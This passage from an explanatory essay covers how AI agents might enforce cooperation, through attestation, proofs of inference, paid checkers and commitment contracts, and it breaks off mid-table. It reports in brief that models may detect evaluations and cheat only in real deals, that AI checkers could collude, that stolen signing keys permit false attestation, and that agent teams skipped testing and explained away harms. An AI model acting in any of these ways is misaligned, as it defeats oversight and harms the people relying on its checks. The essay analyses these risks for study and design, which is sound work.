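CliqueBot's rule fits on one line, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights and the instructions its owner gives it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such weights as incomprehensible to other agents. It may also be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do. Even for ordinary code, no general method can work out the behaviour of every possible program.

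An agent could simulate the other model without understanding its weights, by running a copy on a sample deal to see whether it cheats. But the model may behave well in the test and cheat in the real deal. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither player picks its program at random are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Tests can therefore deter cheating only if the model can't tell them from real deals. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

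But agents may not need to know everything about each other to cooperate. In further simulations, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could learn about the other, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, every equilibrium at 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at 1. These results come from eight very short programs, and Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains before the theory applies to large language models. They worry that AI systems will cooperate too easily, since those assigned to check one another could collude.

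A language model could also write a short program to make the decision for it. Other language models could then read the program, as Lin and colleagues propose. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models read such code by asking them whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

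An accuracy of 88% could be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever its reader predicts that the other program will, and the reader is right equally often about cooperators and defectors. A cooperator then earns 1.76 on average and a defector 1.24. Cooperators earn more as long as the reader is right more than 75% of the time. But a cheat would look for code that the reader misjudges, so accuracy measured on programs that weren't written to deceive the reader probably overstates how well it would do against cheats. Short programs are also limited in the tasks they can do. One can decide whether to release a payment, but it can't translate 200 hotel descriptions.

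### Showing which program ran

If the model itself has to do the work, the other agent can at least ask for evidence of which program is running. Secure hardware provides this evidence through attestation. The processor has a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to read or alter. When a program loads there, the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code. It can then sign a statement containing this fingerprint and one of the program's input and output. Anyone can check the signature against the hardware provider's published key and compare the code's fingerprint with the one they expected.

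Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used Amazon's version of this technology to show that an agent's replies had passed through a published safety filter. When they tampered with the filter, the attestation or the reply, verification detected it every time. The protected agent took 34% longer on average. Each attestation added about a tenth of a second and took 5 milliseconds to check. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent. For models that run on protected Nvidia graphics processors, Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, report a performance loss of at most 7%.

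At these prices many agents could afford attestation, but it verifies less than program equilibrium requires. In Jin and colleagues' set-up, the language model ran on another company's servers and the developer kept its own agent secret, so the attestation covered only the filter and how it was connected. One of the filters they tested missed 46% of unsafe messages, and because its code is public, a dishonest developer can look for ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the result as proof of safety.

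Attestation can cover more than a filter. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which the fingerprint includes the base model, its add-ons and its tools, and agents check one another's fingerprints before working together. This system resembles CliqueBot and has the same weakness, since any update changes the fingerprint. Matching fingerprints don't guarantee cooperation either. CliqueBot contains a rule to cooperate with its copies, but two copies of a language model may cheat each other if their owners' instructions encourage it.

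*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one company's secure hardware, explains that attestation shows which code was loaded, but not whether it is correct. If the code is secret, a stranger can learn little from its fingerprint alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes tying an audit of the code to its fingerprint, so that others can rely on the audit without seeing the code. Somebody still has to carry out the audit, and auditing a language model involves the same difficulty of predicting behaviour. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead uses attestation to show whether an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its authorised job. This is monitoring, which can show that an agent has kept to the rules so far.

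The hardware used for attestation can also be compromised. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers with physical access to fully updated Intel and AMD servers had extracted secret keys, in some cases including the ones that sign attestations. Anyone with a signing key can falsely attest that they are running a cooperative program. The stolen keys also undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the problem to the way the processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can change, and notes that machines in guarded data centres are better protected.

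The risk is greatest in an open market, where the owner of the machine may be the one with a reason to cheat. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* cites one research team's advice against letting just anyone join a network as a trusted node. Following that advice would mean relying on a few cloud companies to keep strangers' agents honest.

### Proofs of the computation itself

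Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting a chip maker. The operator of a model publishes a fingerprint of its weights and attaches to each answer a proof that this model produced it from the given input, without revealing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but that producing one takes a lot of computation. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving a single pass over about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) takes close to 15 minutes.

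Some newer systems are faster and others slower, with the results that Xia and colleagues collect ranging from about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token on different models and machines. If the hotel descriptions come to 40,000 tokens, proving the translation would take between 13 minutes and 10 hours. That delay is acceptable for a job due on Friday, but not for agents that trade many times a second. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which each check reveals only the values along a path through the network and leaves the rest unexamined. Committing to the whole computation takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full proof for the same model.

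A proof like this would show the client that the translator hadn't substituted a cheaper model, so an evaluator might not have to re-run the job. It wouldn't show that the Portuguese was good, or that the translator hadn't sold next season's prices to a rival. Secure hardware might prevent the sale. Schlegel and Sun describe agents that process confidential information in a protected area and verifiably delete it afterwards. If the secret is worth 1,000 dollars, this could protect the client better than a 40-dollar deposit, as long as nobody has broken into the machine.

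## The view that the cost moves to checking

The rule that a deposit must exceed g/p takes p, the chance of detection, as given, but detecting some violations takes work. A contract can detect a missed deadline automatically, but it can't tell that a translation agent used a cheaper model than the one it promised, or that an operator misreported the balances of ten thousand accounts. Some agent has to use computing power to discover such violations and prove them to the contract. On this view, programmable enforcement replaces free riding on punishment with free riding on checking, because everyone who relies on the contract benefits from the checking and each would rather leave it to somebody else.

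### Finding an offence and proving it

Large computations are too expensive to run on a blockchain, because every computer that maintains the ledger would have to repeat them. Many systems therefore run them elsewhere and accept the results provisionally. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to AI models. An operator runs the model and posts the answer, backed by a deposit. The answer becomes final unless somebody submits evidence that it is false, called a fraud proof, within a set period.

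Producing this evidence takes little work on the blockchain. The operator and the challenger agree on the computation's starting state but disagree on its result. The challenger states what the state should be at the halfway point. If the operator agrees, the error must be in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed stretch until a single step remains, and the contract runs that step. A dispute over a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. *Game of Coding* (2026) gives the example of a four-stage calculation in which the two sides agree on the result of the second stage but not the third, so the blockchain has to re-run only the third.

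However, the challenger usually has to repeat the whole computation to find out whether there is anything to dispute. Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016) proposed an early version of this game, with deposits on both sides, in *How to verify computation with a rational network*. They had to assume that somebody on the network would be willing to check. Conway and colleagues rely on at least one party being honest. They calculate that if each of ten checkers has a 50% chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest, but an honest checker may still decide that checking isn't worth the cost.

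### The verifier's dilemma

Suppose an operator posts claims about how much money each account holds, and would gain 50 dollars from a false one. Testing a claim costs a checker 1 dollar. If the checker proves a claim false, the contract rejects it, takes the operator's 950-dollar deposit and pays the checker 100 dollars of it.

If the operator never cheats, the checker loses a dollar on every test, so it stops testing. The operator can then cheat without risk, which makes testing worthwhile again. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

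In equilibrium, each side therefore acts at random, with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. Let c be the cost of a check, R the checker's reward for catching a false claim, g the gain from cheating and S the cheat's loss if caught. When a fraction x of claims are false, a check earns xR − c on average, which is zero when x = c/R. When the checker tests a fraction y of claims, cheating earns (1 − y)g − yS on average, which is zero when y = g/(g + S). With the figures above, 1% of claims are false and the checker tests 5% of them.

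| | Claims that are false | Claims checked | False claims that get through, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 5% | 0.95% |
| Fine doubled to 1,900 dollars | 1% | 2.6% | 0.97% |
| Reward doubled to 200 dollars | 0.5% | 5% | 0.48% |
| Cost of checking halved | 0.5% | 5% | 0.48% |

Doubling the fine doesn't reduce cheating at all. A larger fine makes cheating less attractive at first, but the checker responds by testing less, until cheating is as tempting as before. A larger reward for checkers does reduce cheating, because they are willing to test even when false claims are rarer. This weakens the case for solving poor detection with bigger deposits, since a bigger deposit can make detection worse. (If the contract pays the checker a fixed share of the deposit, a bigger deposit also raises the reward, and cheating does fall.)

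Conway and colleagues also point out that if an operator cheats slightly less often than c/R, say in 0.9% of its claims, a rational checker has no reason to test anything, so nobody ever catches the cheating.

The dilemma changes when the checker is also the victim. If a false claim that gets through costs the checker an amount L, the rate of cheating falls to c/(R + L). In the hotel deal, suppose the client would pay 5 dollars to have a sample of the translations read and lose 100 dollars from a bad translation. Even with no reward for catching the translator, the client checks often enough to hold cheating to 5%. Second-order free riding arises when many agents rely on the same claim, but here the client has nobody else to leave the checking to.

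### Adding more checkers

*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) extends the game to any number of checkers. A rollup processes transactions outside the main blockchain and posts the results to it. In the paper's model, checkers that expose a false claim share the fine paid by the cheat, and all checkers lose their deposits if a false claim gets through.

They find that the chance of at least one checker testing a claim stays at g/(g + S) however many checkers there are, because the cheat cares only whether somebody checks. When another checker joins, each tests just enough less often to keep that chance the same. With five checkers in the example above, each would test about 1% of claims, and the chance of a given claim being tested would remain 5%.

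False claims become more common as the number of checkers grows, because a checker that may have to share the reward needs more cheating to make its work worthwhile. In the five-checker example the rate rises only from 1% to 1.02%, but the increase can be large when checking is frequent. Mamageishvili and Felten consider a rollup that holds $1 billion, with a fine of $1 million for a false claim, deposits of $100,000 for checkers and a cost of $1 per check. A lone checker tests 99.9% of claims, and about 9 claims in 10 million are false. With 12 checkers, each tests 44% of claims, and about 53 in 10 million are false. In both cases a false claim has about one chance in a thousand of going undetected.

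Because a successful false claim could take the whole billion, the expected loss rises from about $0.91 per claim with one checker to about $5.20 with 12. Spending on checks also rises, from $1 per claim to about $5.20. Mamageishvili and Felten recommend having as few checkers as possible, but enough to allow for some being offline.

There is evidence that AI agents leave checking to others even when they have no money at stake. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents, and teams of one manager and eight coders, to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch nearly all cases and keep costs down, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage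 points lower for teams than for single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and more likely to ignore or explain away a harm outside their own task. Asking them to review each other's work didn't reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the team a written safety specification helped most. The equations above don't explain this result, because the agents shared a goal and weren't trying to save on checking costs. But the result also suggests that one agent with a clear duty to check may be better than many agents that could check.

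### Who gets the reward

If several checkers find the same false claim, the contract has to decide whom to pay. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) shows that paying the first to file a fraud proof often fails. The first to file may be the cheat itself, using another name. In the example above, the cheat would recover 100 of its 950 dollars. If the contract paid out the whole deposit as a reward, the cheat would lose nothing, so the contract may have to destroy part of the deposit.

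The order in which the blockchain processes the proofs also matters. If the cheat controls this order and sells first place, its accomplice can outbid everyone, because the money goes back to the cheat. Honest checkers then lose what they spent on checking, however large the reward. If an outside party sells first place, competing checkers bid away nearly all the reward. A random order can work, but the reward has to cover the checking costs of everyone who might have won. If 20 checkers each spend $1 on checking and the winner spends $4 on filing, the reward must be at least $24.

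Lee and colleagues show that paying every checker that files a valid proof can avoid these problems. The total reward must cover everyone's costs, which come to 100 dollars in this example, so the scheme isn't cheaper and still needs more money as the number of checkers grows. But no checker gains by being first. And if fewer than half of the checkers are working with the cheat, the cheat loses more than half of its deposit even when the contract pays out all of it. The scheme doesn't help if the cheat offers a checker more to stay silent than the checker would earn by filing, a possibility that *Calyx* (2025) also raises.

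### When cheating becomes rare

Ideally, nobody would cheat and checkers would check anyway. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, prove that no system of rewards and fines can make this an equilibrium if three conditions hold: checkers report only "success" or "fail", an honest claim always passes, and checking costs something. When every claim is honest, every careful check ends in a report of "success", so a checker can send the same report without looking, receive the same payment and save the cost of checking.

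Large rewards for catching cheats don't get around this, because they have to grow as cheating becomes rarer. If one claim in a million is false and a check costs 1 dollar, a checker needs a reward of more than a million dollars to break even. The theorem still allows the random equilibrium above, in which 1% of claims are false. That rate may be tolerable in a market for small translation jobs, but not where one false claim could empty every account.

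Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, studied the problem when Ethereum still relied on miners. Miners earned money by adding blocks of transactions to the ledger. They were also supposed to check each other's blocks, but checking earned them nothing and delayed their own next block. The researchers measured how long about 324,000 real transactions took to run and used the results to simulate miners that skipped the checks.

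At the block size then in use, skipping checks raised a miner's income by less than 2%. With blocks 16 times as large, which take longer to check, the gain was about 22%. The problem got worse when there were fewer invalid transactions, because a miner that skips checks loses its reward only if it builds on an invalid block and others reject the result. These figures are a worst case, since the simulation assumed full blocks and left out simple payments, which are quick to check.

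### Rewarding and testing checkers

If checkers stop working because there is nothing to find, the system can plant errors for them. In the example above, checking pays whenever more than 1% of claims are false. The system could post false claims slightly more often than that and pay 100 dollars to the checker that finds one. Checkers would then test every claim, and a rational operator would never cheat. But these rewards cost the system just over 1 dollar per claim, which is the cost of the check. The system also pays for 20 times as many checks as before, and if several checkers test each claim, it has to cover all their costs.

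In the Ethereum simulation, planting invalid blocks made skipping checks unprofitable at the block size of the time. When 4% of blocks were deliberately invalid, a miner with a tenth of the network's computing power lost about 5% of its income by skipping checks. With blocks 16 times as large, the same miner still gained 13.6% by skipping them. Planted blocks also slow the network and create extra work for the miners that do check.

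*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to plant something harmless for checkers to find when the job is training an AI model. Training uses random numbers, and the system specifies which ones to use at each stage. At some stages, called flags, the trainer secretly uses one of two permitted alternatives, which are just as good for the model. A checker can find a flag only by re-running the stage, and it earns a reward for reporting which alternative was used. A checker that guesses will be wrong half the time and fined for it.

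This avoids the impossibility result, because checkers now report more than success or failure. Re-running a small sample of stages costs at most a tenth as much as the training. But the reward for a flag must exceed 1.75 times the cost of checking a stage, or five times that cost if a fifth of the stages are flags, as in the experiments. The contract also needs a majority of honest checkers to settle disagreements.

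Another remedy is to fine checkers for staying silent when they should respond. Checkers rarely need to post anything in an honest rollup, so it is hard to tell a working checker from an idle one, as *Looking for Attention* (2025) observes. The paper proposes random tests, and Conway and colleagues describe a similar scheme. Before the operator reveals its answer, each checker combines its own address with the answer it has computed. For a small, random share of checkers, the result means they must respond. A checker that hasn't computed the answer can't tell whether it is one of them, and it pays a fine if it is and doesn't respond.

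Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the fine, exceeds the cost of a check. In Conway and colleagues' example, a check costs $0.001 and a checker has to respond to one request in a thousand, so a fine of slightly more than $1 is enough. The deposits and network fees add about $0.002 per request, twice the cost of the computation. The scheme makes checking worthwhile even if nobody cheats, which rewards for catching cheats cannot do. However, the test shows only that a checker knows the answer, so a checker that copies a false answer from the operator will pass.

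Peer prediction pays checkers based on how their reports compare, and is meant for cases where nobody knows the correct answer. It works poorly on its own when cheating is rare. Common versions pay more for agreement on an unlikely report, but the payment becomes unstable when the chance of a false claim is close to zero and nobody can estimate it. *It Takes Two* therefore combines peer prediction with flags, whose frequency the system knows. Zhao and colleagues prove that honest checkers cover their costs and lazy ones can't expect to profit, provided the other checkers are honest. The proof doesn't cover a group in which every checker expects the others to be lazy. Matsushima and Noda's proposed digital court has a similar weakness.

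### Making checks cheaper

Lowering the cost of a check, c, reduces cheating proportionally, since the equilibrium rate of cheating is c/R. If a check in the example cost 1 cent instead of 1 dollar, the share of false claims would fall from 1% to 0.01%.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed to check a language model's output. A model writes one token at a time, which is slow, but a checker already has the finished text and can process all of it in one pass. Wang and colleagues put the computation for a check at about 1% of that needed to produce the text. In a test with a model of 7 billion weights, checking overhead averaged 0.78% of the model's running time, although checking and recording the results on the blockchain took 3.5% of the total time per request.

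VeriLLM also tests whether checkers have done the work. Each checker first posts a fingerprint of the internal values it calculated, so it can't later change them or copy another checker's. The system then chooses random positions at which the checker must reveal its values, and fines the checker if they don't match the operator's. If a tenth of a checker's values are wrong, the chance that 44 random samples include none of them is less than 1%.

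The comparison must allow for small differences, because different machines round numbers differently. Wang and colleagues ran the same model on two kinds of hardware and found that 1,240 of 3,584 values matched exactly and nearly all the others were close. When the operator used a compressed, cheaper version of the model, 29 matched exactly. *TAO* (2025) allows for similar differences in a system where anyone may re-run a job and challenge the result.

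VeriLLM still depends on most of the checkers across the network being honest. The small group assigned to a job may have a dishonest majority, so an operator whose work the group rejects can ask a larger group to check it again. Like the other remedies, VeriLLM also needs a calculation that somebody can repeat, so it doesn't help judge the quality of a translation.

A contract could check every claim itself using the kind of cryptographic proof that Xia and colleagues survey, and the dilemma would disappear. But the honest operator has to produce the proof, which takes more than 1,000 times the computing power and memory needed to run the model, according to Conway and colleagues. Newer systems are much faster, but a proof for a large model can still take minutes or hours.

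A contract could instead demand proofs at random, as in the file-delivery deal that Mamageishvili and Schlegel analysed. If a proof costs 1,000 times as much as running the model and the contract requires a proof for one job in a thousand, proofs cost about as much per job, on average, as running the model a second time. No checker has to volunteer, but a cheat faces only a one-in-a-thousand chance of detection, so the operator would have to lock up about $50,000 to deter a $50 theft.

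## The view that commitment tools let agents extort each other

Even if checking were free, agents could still use contracts against one another. Programmable enforcement works by letting agents make commitments, which are restrictions on their own future actions that others can see and rely on. An agent can commit to paying for a translation, but it can also commit to walking away from a profitable deal unless the other side hands over nearly all the profit. On this view, agents will race to commit first with the same tools that end free riding, because whoever commits first dictates the terms.

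### The first agent to commit

Suppose agents A and B can make 10 dollars between them if both cooperate, and nothing otherwise. A announces that it will cooperate only if B pays it 9.90. Without a contract, B can ignore this and offer 5 dollars, because A would then have to choose between 5 dollars and nothing. So A first locks up 20 dollars in a smart contract that confiscates the money if A ever cooperates for less than 9.90. Accepting B's offer would now leave A 15 dollars worse off than refusing it. B can see the contract, so it pays 9.90 and keeps 10 cents.

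B could have done the same to A. Committing first is therefore worth 9.80 dollars to either agent, and competing to do so could use up most of the deal's value.

Economists call an agent in A's position a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a dominant firm that commits to a strategy before its rival responds. B, the follower, still gains 10 cents, but in some other games the follower ends up worse off than if nobody could make contracts. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives the example of one agent that owns a coin and another that can trigger a nuclear war fatal to both. Normally the owner keeps the coin, because the other agent won't destroy itself over it. If the second agent can bind itself to start the war automatically unless it gets the coin, the owner hands it over.

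### Contracts that respond to other contracts

B might defend itself with a contract that prevents it from paying more than 5 dollars. This works if B commits before A does. But if A commits first, A can use a contract that rules out any deal with B if B deploys such a defence. Game theorists call this the reverse Stackelberg form, in which the leader commits to a response to each possible choice by the follower instead of to one course of action.

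Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model both forms by treating the choice of a contract as an extra move. They represent a game as a tree whose branches are the players' possible moves. A contract cuts off some of its owner's later branches, but must leave at least one wherever the owner has to move. If the owner can't tell two positions apart, the contract must make the same cuts at both. They find the outcome by adding a branch for every possible contract and working backwards from the end of the game. A game with one contract is the ordinary Stackelberg game, and a game with two contracts, the first of which can depend on the second, is the reverse form.

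The game tree grows quickly as contracts are added. If B can only pay or refuse, and A can then only cooperate or walk away, A has nine possible contracts, including an empty one that restricts nothing. If B can also deploy a contract, and A's contract can depend on B's, A has 81. Since the empty contract is always available, the chance to commit first is never a disadvantage.

With more than two agents, the order in which they commit matters in less obvious ways. Landis and Schwartzbach construct a three-player game in which one agent threatens a second with a move it expects the third to make. The third can remove the threat by committing to a different move before the other two commit, but not if it commits last.

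### Games that contracts leave unchanged

A game is Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can deploy contracts, in any order. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that if a game is resilient when a given number of players can deploy contracts, it is also resilient when fewer can.

There is a fast test for recognising such games when they have only two players and both see every move. But the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists know of no fast method for such problems and doubt that one exists. So an agent that joins a complicated deal with many others can't count on being able to compute whether the others could use contracts against it.

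There is also no result on how common resilient games are. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow designs for a sale, and show only that some contracts are resilient while others with the same purpose are not.

In the first, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of a file, and both parties put down deposits. If the buyer disputes delivery, the contract compares the delivered file with the fingerprint, and a buyer that has disputed wrongly loses its deposit. Suppose the file is worth 100 dollars to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20. An honest sale leaves the buyer 40 dollars better off. But the seller can commit to deliver the real file only if the buyer has committed to dispute it. The buyer complies because, even after paying 60 dollars and losing its deposit, it is 20 dollars better off than without the file.

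This attack works only if the buyer can deploy contracts too. Otherwise the buyer would accept the file when it arrived. The seller doesn't gain from the attack, and the proof assumes that players prefer to hurt each other when they lose nothing by it. The second design sends contested disputes to an oracle that sometimes makes mistakes. It is resilient, partly because a seller that forced a false dispute would risk losing that dispute.

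Resilience isn't always desirable, though, because contracts can solve the prisoner's dilemma only because the game isn't resilient. The same property makes extortion possible. If the first player to commit can also demand payment, it can take 0.99 of the 2 its partner earns when both cooperate, since the partner would earn only 1 by refusing.

### Side contracts as threats

A side contract is a contract that a player deploys to act on its behalf in a game someone else designed. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023), Landis and Schwartzbach show how bidders could use one in the auctions that allocate space in a blockchain's next block. They develop the attack further in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023), which includes an example with three bidders and two places.

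Suppose the bidders value a place at 60, 80 and 100 dollars, and know each other's values. Normally the top two each pay slightly more than 60, just enough to outbid the third, and gain about 20 and 40 dollars. Now the top bidder commits to bid almost nothing if the other two commit to bid even less, and to bid as usual otherwise. If they comply, the top bidder gets a place almost free and the other two draw lots for the remaining one. An even chance of a free place is worth 40 dollars to the middle bidder, more than the 20 it would otherwise gain. The lowest bidder gains 30 on average instead of nothing. So both comply, and the seller's revenue falls from about 120 dollars to almost zero.

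The threat therefore benefits the bidders it is aimed at, and the seller loses. The attack works only if the bidders' valuations are fairly close together, since a bidder that wanted a place much more than the others would rather pay than draw lots. With many bidders whose valuations are spread evenly over a range, the attack works with high probability as long as bidders outnumber places by less than about 53%.

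Commitments can also be used to extort blockchain users. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) models a user who can wait for the next block producer if the first is too expensive. If waiting costs the user a tenth of the trade's value, competition limits the first producer to charging a tenth. But the first producer can commit to charging nothing if any later producer asks for less than the full value. Later producers then earn nothing by undercutting it, and a tiny payment is enough to get them to ask for the full value, so the first producer can take the whole value of the trade.

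Landis and Schwartzbach believe that nobody can carry out this attack today, partly because most blockchains support too limited a set of instructions. They want designers to deal with the problem while it is still theoretical.

### Mediators with interests of their own

A mediator is a program to which agents can hand over their choice of action, under a rule known in advance. Research on cooperation between AI agents often assumes that mediators are neutral. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that real mediators may act strategically, because they learn what the agents intend before anything happens. A mediator, or whoever controls it, can simulate the results and insert the action that earns it the most. For example, in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer that has seen all the bids can add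 a false one just below the highest.

Sun and colleagues also describe a mediator that acts as a traffic light, choosing at random which of two cars may go first. With their payoffs, a car earns 4.3 on average if the choice is fair and 7 if it always has right of way. It could therefore pay the mediator about 2 each time for a favourable signal and still gain. The other car couldn't prove that the choice was rigged, since it could also lose many fair draws in a row. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to be the Stackelberg leader in such systems, perhaps by flooding the network so that their rivals' commitments never reach the mediator.

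Their main real-world evidence is transaction ordering. The computer that produces a block decides which transactions go into it and in what order. The profit available from controlling the order is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. *SoK*, a survey of the subject (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), traces the problem back to a trader's warning on Reddit in 2014, a year before Ethereum launched.

The best-known method is the sandwich attack. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an example from May 2025, in which a trader spent 0.83 ether, Ethereum's currency, on a token called RATO. An attacker bought RATO right before the trader, which drove up the price, and sold it right after. The trader received about 157 million tokens instead of 167 million. The attacker made 0.055 ether but paid 0.053 of it as a transaction fee, so most of the profit went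 to the builder, which assembled the block.

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz et al., 2026) measured sandwich attacks on six blockchains between July 2023 and June 2026, counting only attacks on trades that were supposed to be protected from them. The attackers made more than $346 million after fees, about $345 million of it on Solana, where there were 28 million attacks. Attacks on Solana fell from an average of about 41,000 a day during much of 2024 to about 21,000 after October 2025. On Ethereum, attackers made only about $255,000 from protected trades. Arbitrum and Monad had no persistent attackers, although their protections resemble those of chains that did.

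The party that sets the order of trades isn't always the one that exploits it. In the earlier part of the Solana data, attacks were concentrated around certain validators, but from 2025 the evidence points more towards leaks from particular applications. On Ethereum, no builder stood out, and a single operator seems to have run all seven bots that specialised in private trades. About two-thirds of the victims of successful attacks by these bots had sent their trades through auctions that reveal pending trades to outside traders. Heimbach and colleagues consider these auctions a plausible source of the leaks but can't show that the attacker used them.

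Estimates of MEV vary widely with what they include and how they value it. Mancino and Sevim cite a figure of 233.8 million dollars over the 19 months to March 2025 for trades that exploit price gaps between blockchain exchanges and centralised ones. A public dashboard put sandwich profits at 4.75 million dollars for 30 days in early 2026. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, which runs one of the order auctions, found that three trades in practically worthless tokens made up 99% of that total and that their real profit was close to zero.

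Sandwich attacks support the argument about mediators better than the prediction that agents will extort each other with contracts, because the attacker doesn't threaten anyone. But they do show that competing for position can be expensive. Fees took 59% of the gross profit from attacks on protected Ethereum trades, though only 10% on Solana.

### Requiring everyone's consent

If every agent can veto a contract, no agent has to accept less than it would get without the contract. But the proposer can still keep all the gains, as in the five-agent game.

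Letting several agents make proposals doesn't necessarily help. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, show that the group's total payoff can then fall short of the maximum, because an agent may use its own contract to steer the game towards a point where another proposer has to pay it more. They suggest capping payments if fairness matters, but this can rule out useful deals. Suppose a job costs one agent 6 dollars and is worth 16 to another. A cap of 8 dollars would stop the worker from taking most of the gain, but a cap of 5 would prevent the deal.

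A veto also covers only contracts that ask for consent. A's threat to forfeit 20 dollars needs nobody's signature but its own.

### Committing at the same time

Simultaneous commitment would remove the advantage of going first, which can be large. For example, *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) shows that an attacker who commits first can make it profitable for some validators to deviate from the protocol. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model allows "independent" contracts, which make the same cuts to the game tree whatever contracts the others deploy. These rule out the reverse Stackelberg form, because no contract can punish the deployment of another.

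But A and B still have to agree on a split. Suppose each commits to a demand without seeing the other's, and they make the deal only if the demands add up to 10 dollars or less. If both demand 9.90, both get nothing. Demands of 5 and 5 form an equilibrium, but so do 9.90 and 0.10, because if B expects A to demand 9.90, it can't do better than demanding 0.10. An agent with a reputation for greed could therefore keep its advantage.

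Blockchains also process transactions one after another, so to commit at the same time, agents would have to post sealed contracts and open them later, with a penalty for any agent that saw the others' terms and then refused to open its own.

### Hiding orders

Traders can hide their orders by sending them through private channels instead of announcing them to the whole network. According to the Flashbots post, 85% of trades on Ethereum's exchanges are already sent this way. Some private systems seem to work well. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined rollups with private order queues from January to September 2025 and found that most apparent sandwiches weren't deliberate attacks, and that typical results were close to zero or slightly negative after fees. On Ethereum, however, *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) confirmed 2,932 attacks on privately sent trades in November and December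 2024, which cost the victims about $409,000.

The private channels now in use still let someone see the order before it goes through, so traders have to trust that party instead of the whole network. Cryptography can reduce the need for this trust, but Sun and colleagues warn that it slows systems down and limits what contracts can do.

Keeping contracts private also does little against threats. A wants B to see its contract, because a hidden threat wouldn't change B's behaviour. B could hide its own contract so that A's contract can't react to it, but A can commit to walking away from any agent that won't show that it has agreed to pay.

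### Voting on the split

Agents could instead vote on how to divide the gains, as some experiments let language-model agents do. The decision would then belong to a majority instead of the first proposer, but the majority may be just as selfish. In the five-agent game, three agents could vote to leave the other two with 10 coins each and share the remaining 130, about 43 each. Requiring unanimity would protect the other two, but it would also let any agent hold out for most of the gain.

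Votes are also open to outside threats. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024) describes how the investors who supply an exchange's funds can use a contract called Grim Forker against its governing body. The contract commits them to a threat to fork the exchange, which means setting up a rival copy. The governing body can still vote on fees, but this commitment changes what each result would cost it.

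## The view that contracts cannot cover enough

A smart contract enforces extortionate terms as reliably as fair ones, but it can enforce only terms that depend on something it can check. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that if a contract can't distinguish between situations that call for different actions, self-interested agents will sometimes do worse than they could, whatever penalties it contains. Economists call such a contract incomplete. Huang and colleagues want developers to build prosocial agents, which give weight to other agents' payoffs as well as their own.

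### A software project with hidden effort

Their main example is a software project that two firms' agents build together. Each agent can work hard on its share, slack, or contribute nothing and use what the other builds. The contract can detect when an agent contributes nothing, but not how much effort an agent put into the code it delivers.

The payoffs below follow a formula from Huang and colleagues' experiments, simplified to three choices. Each entry is the number of coins an agent earns from the choice on the left.

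| | Partner works hard | Partner slacks | Partner contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
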